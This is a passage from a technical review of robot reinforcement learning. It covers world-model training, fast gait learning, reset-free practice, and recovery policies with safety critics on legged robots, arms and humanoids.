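where $v$ is the critic's estimate, $H$ is the last predicted step and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the target trusts the critic after a single step. If it is 1, the target adds up all the predicted rewards and consults the critic only at the end. A value in between spreads the risk, because the world model's errors grow with each predicted step, while the critic's errors feed back into its own training.

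The A1 had a harder task than in the 20-minute runs because it began on its back and had no reset policy. Its reward had five parts, in a fixed order: being upright, then having the hips, shoulders and knees in a standing position, then moving forward. Each part counted only while the robot satisfied the earlier ones to at least 70%, so the robot could get some reward before it could walk. It rolled onto its feet within five minutes and learned to stand about 20 minutes later. After about an hour it was walking with a pronking gait, in which all four legs push off together.

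Wu and colleagues also tried ordinary soft actor-critic on the same task. It learned to roll over but not to stand or walk, and during training the team had to free the robot's legs from a locked position. This is weak evidence against reusing data many times, because Smith and colleagues got a related algorithm to work on the same type of robot after adding normalisation, tight joint limits and a standing start. The step counts, 72,000 for Dreamer and 20,000 for Smith and colleagues' method, don't show which learns faster, because only Dreamer's robot also had to learn to stand up.

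Another weakness of the walking curve is that it comes from a single training run, and its shading represents variation within that run, not between runs. The experiment therefore shows that an A1 can learn to walk in an hour this way, but not how often such training succeeds.

Dreamer needed longer to teach robot arms to move objects between two bins. A UR5 arm learned from camera images and a reward of 1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it back in the same bin and 10 for dropping it in the other. It started to improve after about two hours and was moving 2.5 balls a minute within eight hours. Two standard algorithms learned only to pick up a ball and drop it in the same bin. The cheaper XArm reached 3.1 objects a minute in ten hours, about as fast as a person operating it by remote control.

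The XArm had trained after dark, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose and cast hard shadows across the scene. It needed about five more hours of training to recover. A change in lighting can thus make a reliable arm unreliable without any hardware fault, which is a reason to keep the force limits in place after training seems finished. Wu and colleagues also warn that many hours of learning wear a robot out and may require repairs.

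An algorithm without a world model did about as well as Dreamer at driving a small wheeled robot to a fixed spot. World models seem to help most when reward is rare or the task has several stages.

Some later world-model projects for legged robots have gone back to simulators. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trained its model on thousands of simulated robots in parallel, then ran the resulting policies on real robots with no further learning. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) trained a world model on simulated data, then used it to control a real four-legged robot.

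*Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) trained from scratch on hardware. Its "semi-structured" model builds in some known physics and learns the rest from the robot's experience, which is why it needs so little data. Because an engineer writes part of the model by hand, it falls somewhere between a world model and a simulator.

### Eight minutes of practice, up to forty minutes of work

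In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) cut the practice time again with CrossQ, an algorithm that goes back to one update per step. CrossQ is a version of soft actor-critic that drops the target networks and uses *batch normalisation* in the critic. Batch normalisation rescales signals according to their average and spread across a batch of examples. Careless use of it causes trouble because the current actions in a batch come from the replay buffer and the next actions come from the latest policy, so the two groups have different averages. CrossQ passes both groups through the network together and normalises them as one.

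On a simulated robot, CrossQ learned a good gait in about a minute of training, while DroQ took nearly five times as long. CrossQ also had the fewest falls of the algorithms tested. Penalties for tilting, spinning and using a lot of torque halved the number of simulated falls compared with a reward for speed alone.

The physical robot was a HoneyBadger, a 12-kilogram machine with twelve motors. Because each step needed so little computing, the team could run it from an ordinary laptop at 40 actions a second, twice the A1's rate, so 20,000 steps took about eight minutes. They trained it in an office and on outdoor cobblestones. In some runs the policy chose joint angles directly, and in others it adjusted the output of a *gait generator*, a program that already makes the robot trot on the spot. In most runs the team trained the robot to walk forward, but in the last two, which lasted 50,000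 steps, they trained it to walk in any direction. The table gives the results of Bohlinger and colleagues; the total time includes testing the finished policy.

| Place and task | Algorithm and control | Top speed (m/s) | Falls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forward | Soft actor-critic (20 updates per step), joint angles | 0.013 | 43 | 40 min |
| Office, forward | CrossQ, joint angles | 0.85 | 15 | 25 min |
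| Office, forward | CrossQ, gait generator | 0.3 | 38 | 30 min |
| Cobblestones, forward | CrossQ, joint angles | 0.25 | 19 | 19 min |
| Cobblestones, forward | CrossQ, gait generator | 0.33 | 39 | 17 min |
| Cobblestones, any direction | CrossQ, joint angles | did not learn | 6 | 25 min |
| Cobblestones, any direction | CrossQ, gait generator | 0.25 forward, 0.15 sideways | 43 | 33 min |

To the team's knowledge, 0.85 metres per second was the fastest gait a four-legged robot had learned on hardware in a few minutes. But eight minutes of practice took 17 to 40 minutes of somebody's time. A person had to pick the robot up after falls and turn it round at the edge of the practice area, and safety triggers stopped it whenever a joint neared its limit.

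The gait generator is the most instructive case for safety. It looked safer in simulation, where the robot never fell while training with it. On hardware, it led to roughly twice as many falls as direct control, or more. The team blames the joint-limit triggers, which the generator's movements kept setting off, causing many unnecessary falls. Abruptly stopping a walking robot to protect it can make it fall, and this problem had not appeared in simulation.

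A low fall count can also be misleading, so comparisons of falls need to include speed. In the run with only six falls, the robot stopped trying to walk and stood still.

Soft actor-critic's poor result in the office doesn't prove much about CrossQ, because the same robot ran at 20 actions a second with one algorithm and 40 with the other, and the smoothing filters also differed. Each set-up has only one result, so small differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

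### A heavy robot that did not fall

Forty falls are tolerable for a 12-kilogram robot on an office floor. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a 60-kilogram Unitree B1, which did not fall in any of five trials. Each trial lasted nearly an hour, and the robot reached 0.1 metres per second after about ten minutes and 0.3 after forty.

Their method, ROGER, changes the balance between speed and stability as the robot trains. The weight on forward speed is

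$$\lambda_0 = 1 - \min\Big(1,\; \sum_j \big(\tilde R_j / \tau_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\tilde R_j$ is an estimate of how far the robot tilts, sideways or forwards, with a wide margin for random variation, and $\tau_j$ is the limit, 0.2 radians or about 11 degrees. The rest of the weight goes to penalties for tilting. If the robot tilts sideways by half the limit and not at all forwards, speed keeps 75% of the weight. At the limit it has none, and the policy learns only to tilt less. Partway through one run the robot began to rock, the weights shifted, and over the next five episodes it slowed slightly and steadied itself.

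Other parts of the set-up made falls unlikely. The policy adjusted a rhythm generator and controlled only eight joints, while the joints that swing the legs sideways were fixed. All its weights started at zero with the robot standing, so its first movements were probably small. It explored by changing its weights slightly for each episode of about three strides, which avoids the jitter of drawing a new random action at every time step. The team had also chosen the settings by searching in simulation.

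Their simulated comparison helps to separate these causes. With the same generator but a reward for speed alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, so the generator didn't guarantee stability. A well-chosen fixed penalty for tilting kept the robot within the limit almost as well as ROGER did, with three breaches in 25,000 steps against ROGER's one in 50,000. ROGER's clearer advantage was its speed of 0.6 metres per second, twice that reached with the fixed penalty. Finding a good fixed penalty also requires a search, which could be destructive on a 60-kilogram robot.

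Five trials without a fall are encouraging but few. Even if the robot normally fell in almost half of its trials, it would still complete five in a row without falling about one time in twenty. The team evidently thought it might fall, because it trained with slack safety ropes attached to a 15-kilogram wheeled frame, which it had to drag along. A person also turned the robot round when it neared the edge of the space.

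The robot later learned to walk on gravel, on a whiteboard slick with machine oil, and while carrying almost 10% of its own weight. It could not handle a field of steps up to 10 centimetres high until the team started it from a gait that already trotted on the spot. ROGER also depends on a body whose movement changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. A simulated one-legged hopper still fell while training with ROGER.

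### Humanoids

*Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists three difficulties in training humanoids on hardware: exploratory movements easily upset the robot's balance, resetting it takes a lot of labour, and its own sensors cannot easily measure the speed needed to calculate the reward. Laboratories usually hang the robot from a fixed frame, but the frame drags on it and restricts the movements it can try.

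Their alternative was to hang a small humanoid (56 cm, 3.4 kg) from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The arm can follow the humanoid, take some of its weight and lift it when it fails. With this support, the humanoid learned from scratch to swing back and forth within 15 minutes. The reward was the strength of the regular pull measured by a force sensor in the arm. For walking, however, the team started from a policy trained in a simulator. Hu and colleagues know of one notable earlier project in which a much simpler humanoid learned to move forward directly on hardware.

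Bohlinger and Peters are working towards walking from scratch. Their STRIDE method, from November 2026, deals with the missing speed measurement by rewarding acceleration, which a sensor inside the robot can measure. The main term of the reward is proportional to

$$\bar a\,(2\bar g - \bar a) = \bar g^2 - (\bar a - \bar g)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the robot's smoothed acceleration and $\bar g$ is the acceleration it should have. The reward is highest when the two match, and a robot that stands still gets exactly zero. That removes the temptation in the A1's reward, which gave half marks for standing still. A second term rewards the robot for holding its speed once it is moving.

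The method also uses the robot's symmetry to get two training examples from each recorded step. Half the time, it trains on the mirror image, with left and right swapped, so what it learns about one leg applies to the other.

Finally, STRIDE uses stiff, well-damped joints, whereas the Minitaur projects kept theirs soft for safety. In simulation, the Booster T1 learned to walk in 13 minutes with 437 falls when its joints were stiff, compared with 66 minutes and 2,567 falls when they were softer. Bohlinger and Peters suggest that stiff joints make the effect of each action more predictable. But a stiff leg also hits the floor harder, which the number of simulated falls doesn't reflect. If each fall on hardware did several times as much damage, much of the benefit would disappear.

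In simulation, both the T1 and the Unitree G1 learned to walk within 14 minutes' worth of steps in every run, although there were only two runs for each. On a physical humanoid, about 440 falls would add 37 to 73 minutes of getting up, even if it recovered as fast as the small Go1 does. Bohlinger and Peters plan to try the method on the physical robots next. They expect the acceleration sensor to cause trouble there because its small errors, which were absent in simulation, will build up in the robot's estimate of its own speed.

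## Training without a person resetting the robot

Bohlinger and colleagues needed up to 40 minutes to give their robot eight minutes of walking practice, partly because a person kept picking it up and turning it round. Ha and colleagues counted hundreds of human interventions in the two-hour Minitaur run of 2018. A team can manage this for an afternoon, but robot hands and arms often need tens of hours to learn a task. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue that, for many tasks, having to stop collecting data until someone resets the robot is a bigger problem than collecting it slowly.

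In *reset-free training*, no person returns the robot or the objects to their starting positions after each attempt. Instead, the training setup has to get the robot out of states where it can't practise, such as lying on its back, and keep giving it new attempts at the parts of the task it hasn't learned.

### What goes wrong without resets

The simplest approach is to let an ordinary learning algorithm run without resets. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on a simulated task, swinging a hanging ball up into a cup. The reward was 1 whenever the ball was in the cup. Once the policy had caught the ball, it could earn the maximum reward by holding still, so it stopped practising the catch. The policy failed when the team tested it with the ball hanging below the cup. Nothing in this task was dangerous or irreversible, so the failure came purely from the missing resets.

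In *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020), Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target position. With the object's exact position and a handwritten reward, soft actor-critic took about 200,000 steps to do well in training with resets and 500,000 without. But the policies trained without resets did very badly when the team tested them from other starting positions. The object had spent most of the training near its target, so the replay buffer contained few examples of bringing it there from elsewhere. When the policy had to work from camera images instead of exact positions, reset-free training failed even when judged by performance during training.

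Resets determine the states from which the robot must learn to succeed. Without resets, the reward may rise only because the object is already sitting at its goal, so checking whether the robot has learned the task requires tests from fresh starting positions.

### Getting up after a fall

The most basic reset for a walking robot is standing up after a fall. Ha and colleagues wrote a stand-up routine for their Minitaur by hand, which they say wasn't difficult because the robot's body is simple. But the routine has to work from whatever position the robot lands in, and a more complicated robot would need a new one.

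*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) trained a reset policy for the Unitree A1 instead. Training took place in a simulator, where a virtual A1 fell from about half a metre, facing any direction, rolled sideways by up to 135 degrees and pitched by up to 45. The policy earned reward for rolling the robot right side up and, once it was upright, for matching a standing pose as well. The policy learned to make the robot roll and jump back onto its feet, or to steady it if it had landed upright.

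The team then ran this policy on the physical robot with no further training. It succeeded every time on grass, carpet, a doormat and memory foam. The manufacturer's roll-over routine was slower, and less reliable on the foam.

The walking and side-stepping policies, like the policy for getting up, began in simulation, and training on the real robot then improved them. The robot learned to pace steadily on a lawn in under two hours, and to side-step on each indoor surface in under two and a half. Its perfect record of getting up therefore covers only falls from gaits that already partly worked. An untrained policy may leave the robot in stranger positions, although the wide range of simulated drops should help with those.

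A robot that can stand up may still leave its practice area. When this A1 did, a person carried it back. The robot estimated its position from its own sensors, and the error grew over several episodes, which probably made it harder to keep the robot near the centre.

### Walking back to the centre

Ha and colleagues made the return journey part of the training. Their Minitaur learned to walk in several directions, and a simple program, the scheduler, chose which direction to practise next. The reward at each step was

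$$r = w_1\,\Delta x + w_2\,\Delta y + w_3\,\Delta\theta - 0.001\,|\ddot a|^2,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances the robot moved forwards and sideways, relative to the way it faced at the start of the episode, and $\Delta\theta$ is how far it turned. The last term penalises jerky commands. The weights define the task: $(1, 0, 0)$ means walking forwards, and $(0, 0, 0.5)$ means turning left.

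Before each episode, the scheduler has the robot practise walking forwards if the centre of the area is in front of it and backwards if the centre is behind it. Alternating the two gaits would not work, because one may improve faster than the other and gradually carry the robot out of the area.

This works only if every task has an opposite and a half-trained policy usually moves the robot at least slightly in the right direction. The Minitaur met the second condition after 10 to 20 attempts, when it began to move at least a centimetre the right way. Before that it hardly moved from the centre, so its mistakes did little harm. Each direction had its own policy, critic and replay buffer because sharing them brought no clear benefit.

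The team trained forward and backward walking three times on a flat area of 5 by 2 metres. Two runs needed no manual resets. The third needed two, when the robot got stuck in a corner, although the paper's introduction reports none on flat ground. Learning both gaits took an hour and a half. In a longer session with four tasks, the robot also learned to turn a full circle on the spot within ten seconds. This turn would be hard to program by hand because the robot's legs swing only forwards and backwards.

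The robot needed more manual resets on more difficult surfaces. Learning to walk in both directions took five and a half hours on a memory-foam mattress and four and a half on rubber doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues blame the smaller practice areas more than the surfaces. The mattress had about a quarter of the area of the flat floor. In their simulations, the robot left small areas more often than large ones, which supports this explanation. At every size, though, the scheduler cut exits to between 5% and 10% of the number for a robot learning a single direction.

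Neither the stand-up routine nor any of the walking experience came from a simulator. The robot could still get stuck in corners, because a robot that has learned only to walk forwards and backwards may be unable to turn out of them.

### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

Each fall still cost the Minitaur more than 12 seconds, so Ha and colleagues also tried to make falls rarer. Their limit on tilt keeps the average of this margin from falling below zero:

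$$f = \min\big(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\big).$$

A robot pitched forward by 10 degrees with no roll has a margin of 5 degrees. At 20 degrees of pitch, the margin is −5 degrees.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm adds the margin to the reward with a weight $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \lambda f_t\Big].$$

A second critic, $S$, estimates future margins the way the ordinary critic $Q$ estimates future rewards. The policy then shifts towards actions with high $Q + \lambda S$.

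The multiplier changes during training. In its basic form, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the robot has been tilting too far, the average margin is negative, so $\lambda$ rises and staying level matters more. If the robot has been well within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can concentrate on walking.

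The team compared this method with fixed penalties in simulation, using five random starts for each. With no penalty, the robot fell over 100 times before it learned to walk. With the learned multiplier, it fell about 40 times. The best fixed weight did better still, but a weight 100 times larger emphasized staying level so much that it reduced the reward. The learned multiplier's advantage is therefore that nobody has to search for the right weight on hardware. Ha and colleagues don't give fall counts for the physical robot, so the multiplier's benefit there is less certain.

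The average margin can also stay positive when the robot falls. If the robot spends 99 steps with 12 degrees to spare and one step 60 degrees past the limit, the average margin is still above 11 degrees, so the multiplier goes down even though the robot has fallen.

### Learning to undo the task

Many tasks, unlike walking forwards, have no obvious opposite. For these, Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* earns reward for returning to states like the starting one. The policies take turns, so each attempt at the task is followed by an attempt to undo it.

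The reset policy's critic has a second use. Before the robot carries out an action $a$ proposed by the forward policy, the program checks whether

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the estimated probability of getting back to the start. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any forward-policy action that leaves less than an estimated 40% chance of return. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

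Early in training, the reset policy can return the robot to its starting state only from nearby states, so the forward policy can't go far. As the reset policy improves, the program allows more of the forward policy's actions, and the robot explores further. Later recovery policies build on the idea of taking control before a failure.

The check relies on the critic, which can be badly wrong about states it has never seen. The team therefore trained 20 critics from different random weights and blocked an action if any of them rated it too low. With a single critic, a simulated arm never learned to push a puck to its target and still needed many manual resets. Too much caution can also stop learning. In the grid world, only the version that required all the critics to agree before blocking an action explored well at high thresholds.

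If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the program treats the state as irreversible and requests a manual reset. The puck-pushing arm eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many as in ordinary training, and it ended with a higher reward because it wasted less time at the bottom. Allowing more reset attempts reduces the number of manual resets, but the robot learns nothing while trying to escape a state it can't leave. Raising the pushing arm's limit from one attempt to four cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

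The method's main weakness, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has been in that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. They tested it only in simulation, where going over a cliff does no damage. On hardware, the first fall might end the training. The method also counts every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. And a physical robot has to judge from its sensors whether a reset has worked, while in simulation this is known exactly.

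### Looking for unfamiliar starting points

When a reset policy always returns to the same place, the forward policy learns to succeed mostly from that place. R3L, a 2020 system by Zhu and colleagues, replaces the reset policy with a *perturbation policy* trained to put the objects into unfamiliar positions. The forward and perturbation policies take turns, each running for a fixed number of steps.

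R3L uses two networks to reward unfamiliar camera images. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each image. Its predictions become accurate for images it has seen often and stay poor for new ones, so the size of the error serves as the reward. The forward policy's reward comes mainly from a *classifier*, a network that learns to distinguish 200 example images of the finished task from images the robot produces in training. Collecting the examples took under an hour per task.

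The team then left a physical three-fingered hand to practise unattended, with one camera as its only sensor. It learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a chosen angle and to slide four beads along a rod to within 2 centimetres of their target positions. One task took about 5 hours and the other 17, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which. After around 20 hours, the bead policy succeeded in more than 80% of its tests, compared with 10% for random movement. Without the perturbation policy, training on the same hand produced policies that failed from most starting positions.

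The hand learned from physical practice, without a simulator, but these tasks contain almost no irreversible states, because the valve is fixed to its mounting and the beads can't leave the rod. With loose objects, a search for novelty could lead a robot to knock a cup off its table, since a cup on the floor would be very unfamiliar. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, found in simulation that in larger spaces the novelty-seeking policy could also drift far from the useful starting positions, which slowed learning.

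### Several tasks that reset one another

A year after R3L, *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheduler idea from walking directions to a set of hand movements. The robot was a four-fingered hand on an arm, and its hardest task was to turn a three-pronged object in its palm. The hand kept dropping the object, and a single reset policy would have had to learn the whole recovery at once.

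The team divided the recovery into smaller tasks. The robot pushes the object back to the middle of the table, picks it up, flips it into its palm and then tries to turn it. Each task has its own reward, policy and replay buffer. A handwritten *task graph* determines what to practise next from the current state. If the robot drops the object while turning it, the graph sends it back to the first task, so every failure leads to practice at another task. At first the robot spent most of its time pushing the object back to the middle. As it got better at this, it had more chances to practise picking the object up, and so on through the sequence.

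After about 60 hours, the hand turned the object correctly in 70% of its tests. In a second experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to pick up a pipe and insert it into a fitting on a wall, with a success rate of over 60%. The team compared the method with a single reset policy and with a novelty-seeking policy on two simulated tasks, inserting a light bulb and dunking a basketball. Neither alternative reached the later stages.

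The robot trained unattended for long periods, and the hardware policies did not start in a simulator. However, a motion-capture system, which tracks an object with fixed cameras, supplied the position of the object that the hand was turning, so the team's description of the training as free of special instrumentation is too generous. Engineers also scripted the arm's movement during the pick-up and froze the fingers during the pipe insertion. These choices left the robot less to learn and fewer ways to go wrong. The hand itself was unusually tough and could run for more than 100 hours without breaking.

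No task in the graph deals with an object that has left the table, so the workspace layout has to prevent objects from leaving it. Even when objects stay on the table, the method depends on the engineer foreseeing every kind of failure the robot must recover from.

### Demonstrations of doing and undoing

For each task, Sharma and colleagues had a person use a game controller to record 50 demonstrations of doing it with a robot arm and 50 of undoing it. Their method, MEDAL++, then trained a forward policy to do the task and a backward policy to undo it, both from camera images.

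The backward policy earns reward for reaching any state like those the person passed through while completing the task, except the last few, rather than for returning to one particular starting state. The forward policy therefore starts sometimes close to finishing the task and sometimes far from it, while the robot stays mostly in states a person has already visited. This varies the starting states more cautiously than R3L's novelty reward does.

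Training took 10 to 30 hours per task and produced about 300,000 steps of experience. People reset the scene repeatedly during the first half hour, to vary the positions of the objects, and then about once an hour. They sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. Resetting the scene every 200 steps, as in the conventional training that the team simulated for comparison, would have required about 1,500 resets.

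The table compares the trained policies with *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to copy the forward demonstrations. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, starting positions like those in the demonstrations | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
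| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Sharma and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one. This probably raises the numbers in both columns, but the gains are still large. In the cube task, some of the gain came from practising with more starting positions. The demonstrations covered only a narrow set, but the cube landed in many others during practice. With the cloth, the robot also learned to try again after a missed grasp, whereas the policy copied from the demonstrations often carried on towards the hook with an empty gripper.

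MEDAL++ trained policies for a physical arm without a simulator, but it needed hourly resets because the robot could get stuck in states it was physically able to leave. It stayed stuck because it never tried the actions that would have freed it. Whether a state is irreversible therefore depends on what the policy has learned as well as on the robot's mechanics.

### A robot arm that resets a humanoid

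A humanoid can't safely learn from its falls in this way. In Robot Trains Robot, Hu and colleagues use a robot arm to support a small humanoid on elastic ropes and to reset it after a failure.

For walking, the humanoid practises on a treadmill so that it stays within the arm's reach. The arm yields to the humanoid's horizontal movements but controls the height of the ropes, lowering them by 2 centimetres over 50,000 steps until they give almost no support. If the humanoid pitches too far or pulls hard to one side, the program ends the attempt and the arm lifts the humanoid for another.

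The team tested each part of this arrangement in three training runs. When the arm stayed still, it often dragged the humanoid backwards. With the ropes high throughout, the humanoid scored well in training by leaning on them, then did badly once the arm lowered them for the test. With the ropes low from the start, it fell often and learned more slowly. Lowering the ropes gradually gave the best results. In the final tests, the vertical force on the ropes averaged about 1 newton, or 3% of the humanoid's weight, down from nearly 4 newtons before the hardware training.

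The walking policy had already learned in 1,000 simulated environments with different friction, weights and joint properties. The policy receives its sensor readings and a list of numbers that represents these conditions. On hardware, the team adjusted only this list, and twenty minutes of training doubled the walking speed. When they adjusted the whole policy instead, it improved at first and then collapsed. For a humanoid, keeping most of a working policy fixed may protect the robot as well as speed up learning, since there are fewer ways for an update to ruin its balance.

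Training for the swinging task started from scratch on hardware, because it is hard to simulate how the ropes move. During parts of the training, the arm moved in time with the swing to amplify it. Humanoids that had this help learned faster than those hanging from a still arm, apparently because the critic had examples of good swings to learn from.

The arm can lift the robot back up after a fall, but it can't repair a damaged joint or cool an overheated motor. It can carry only 5 kilograms, and a person has to design a support schedule for each task. Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane for full-sized humanoids. Either would protect the humanoid, but a machine that strong would be a new danger to anyone nearby.

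### Choosing the next task instead of restoring the scene

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether the robot should reset the scene. Putting objects back after an arbitrary failure can be harder than the task itself, and a robot that could do it reliably would already have many of the skills it is meant to learn. Their system, FIND, leaves the objects where they are and looks for something useful to practise from there.

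A *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images in words, takes over much of the work of a human supervisor. It looks at the table and decides which of eight tasks are possible. The tasks form four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. The system then favours the tasks that the robot does badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate in the last 20 attempts at task $i$, the probability of choosing it is

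$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in F} w_j}, \qquad w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1-\hat p_i),$$

where $F$ is the set of tasks that are possible at that moment. If the robot can either close the drawer, at which it succeeds 90% of the time, or stack the cubes, at which it succeeds 50% of the time, it will choose stacking five times out of six. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that it occasionally repeats even a task it has mastered.

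After each attempt, the vision-language model compares images from before and after and labels the attempt a success or failure, which determines the reward. In tests with 100 examples for each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified which tasks were possible in 96 and whether the robot had succeeded in all 100. With only 100 examples, the true error rate for detecting success could still be as high as about 3%.

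The robot arm starts with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns images and an instruction into movements. Fang and colleagues first trained this model further on 50 real-robot demonstrations of each task. During practice they kept it fixed and trained a small second policy to correct its actions. The robot replaces the original action with the corrected one only if the critics predict a large enough improvement. In five runs, the average success rate across the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. Without the rule for accepting corrections, or without the preference for weak tasks, the robot improved much less.

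One typical FIND run lasted six hours and included 456 attempts. People had to rearrange the objects 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. MEDAL++ needed a reset only about once an hour, but the comparison is rough because FIND's robot was practising eight tasks with several loose objects on the same table.

The 30 interruptions came from situations that this robot still couldn't reverse. In 21 cases it had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had pushed objects together so that it couldn't separate them, and in only two had something rolled or slid out of the arm's reach. Fang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to arrangements, such as a mug lying at an odd angle, that were rare in the training data and that the original model was poor at recovering from.

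## Recovery policies that take over before a failure

A *recovery policy* takes control when a robot seems to be heading for a failure and steers it back to safety. It is meant to keep the robot out of states like those that interrupted FIND.

The design pairs a *task policy*, which explores and learns the task as usual, with a *recovery policy*. Before an action from the task policy reaches the motors, a *safety critic* estimates how likely the action is to lead to failure. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Eysenbach and colleagues' early aborts work the same way, except that their reset policy has to return the robot to its starting state, while a recovery policy only has to reach a safe state nearby.

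### What the safety critic estimates

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic that several later systems adopted. Its estimates satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s) + (1-c(s))\; g\; Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\,\big],$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if the robot has failed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $g$ is a discount factor, separate from the one for reward. The episode ends at a failure, and the factor $1-c(s)$ keeps anything later from counting. If $g$ were 1, the estimate would be the probability that the robot ever fails.

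With $g$ below 1, failures further in the future count for less. If failure is certain $k$ steps ahead, the estimate is $g^k$. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the robot acts 20 times a second. With $g = 0.65$, the estimate is 0.42 two steps before the failure but only 0.27 three steps before, so the recovery policy gets two steps of warning, or 0.1 seconds. With $g = 0.95$, it gets 23 steps, or about 1.2 seconds, which is how long a toppling robot may need to get a foot under itself.

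The estimate also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. If the failure has a 50% chance of happening, the critic with the 0.95 discount warns nine steps ahead instead of 23.

A longer warning causes more false alarms. An untrained policy might have a 3% chance of falling at every step, so that it falls after 1.7 seconds on average. The equation then gives an estimate of 0.05 with the shorter discount and 0.36 with the longer one. Because 0.36 is above the threshold and applies in every state, the recovery policy would never hand back control and the task policy would never practise. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in *Recovery RL* when they mapped their critic's estimates around obstacles. When they raised the discount too far, the estimated risk spread until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

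The threshold sets how much risk the robot accepts. In a simulated test by Srinivasan and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The robot took the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and a longer route with a threshold of 0.05.

### A surgical robot that practised after staged collisions

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their method, Recovery RL, on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. Guided only by images from an overhead camera, an arm had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

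Before the task policy started practising, the team trained the safety critic and the recovery policy on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them in collision. They collected these steps by placing the arm at random positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. The recovery policy learned to choose the actions the critic rated least risky, and both kept learning during practice. For this robot, the discount was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05, which gives five steps of warning before a collision that is certain to happen.

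The team compared Recovery RL with ordinary soft actor-critic and with a single policy that used a learned multiplier to balance reward against predicted risk, much as Ha and colleagues did for tilt. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per collision as the better of the two alternatives. The advantage is clear, but each method had only three runs, and the ratio can improve through extra successes as well as fewer collisions.

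The surgical robot's arm still hit obstacles, but never while the recovery policy was in control. The critic had failed to detect the danger. In a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others without toppling them, over 95% of failures happened with the recovery policy already in control. There the critic had detected the danger, but too late or in a situation that the recovery policy couldn't fix. A better critic would help the surgical robot, while the block task needs earlier detection or a better recovery policy.

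On the same block task, Recovery RL did far worse without advance training on the staged failures. Freezing the critic and recovery policy once practice began hurt its performance much less. The team normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough. If failures were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, only about 18 of those 1,000 steps included a toppled block.

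### A walking robot with hand-set alarms

Yang and colleagues replaced the safety critic with a *trigger set*, a list of warning signs they wrote by hand, since engineers usually know something about what a fall looks like. For the Unitree A1, the recovery controller takes over if the body drops below 20 centimetres, rises above 30 centimetres, tilts by more than 15 degrees, moves sideways faster than half a metre per second or rolls too quickly.

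Deciding when to return control to the task policy is harder. If the recovery controller returns it as soon as the warning signs disappear, the task policy may cause them again at once, and control switches back and forth. Yang and colleagues therefore use a simplified physics model of the robot to predict what the task policy would do next. The recovery controller returns control only if the predicted states stay outside the trigger set throughout a chosen period.

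They tested this look-ahead in simulation on a 24-kilogram robot learning a "catwalk" gait, with its left and right feet close together. They compared it with a version of Recovery RL whose safety critic had been trained in a simulator on a policy meant to make the robot fall.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
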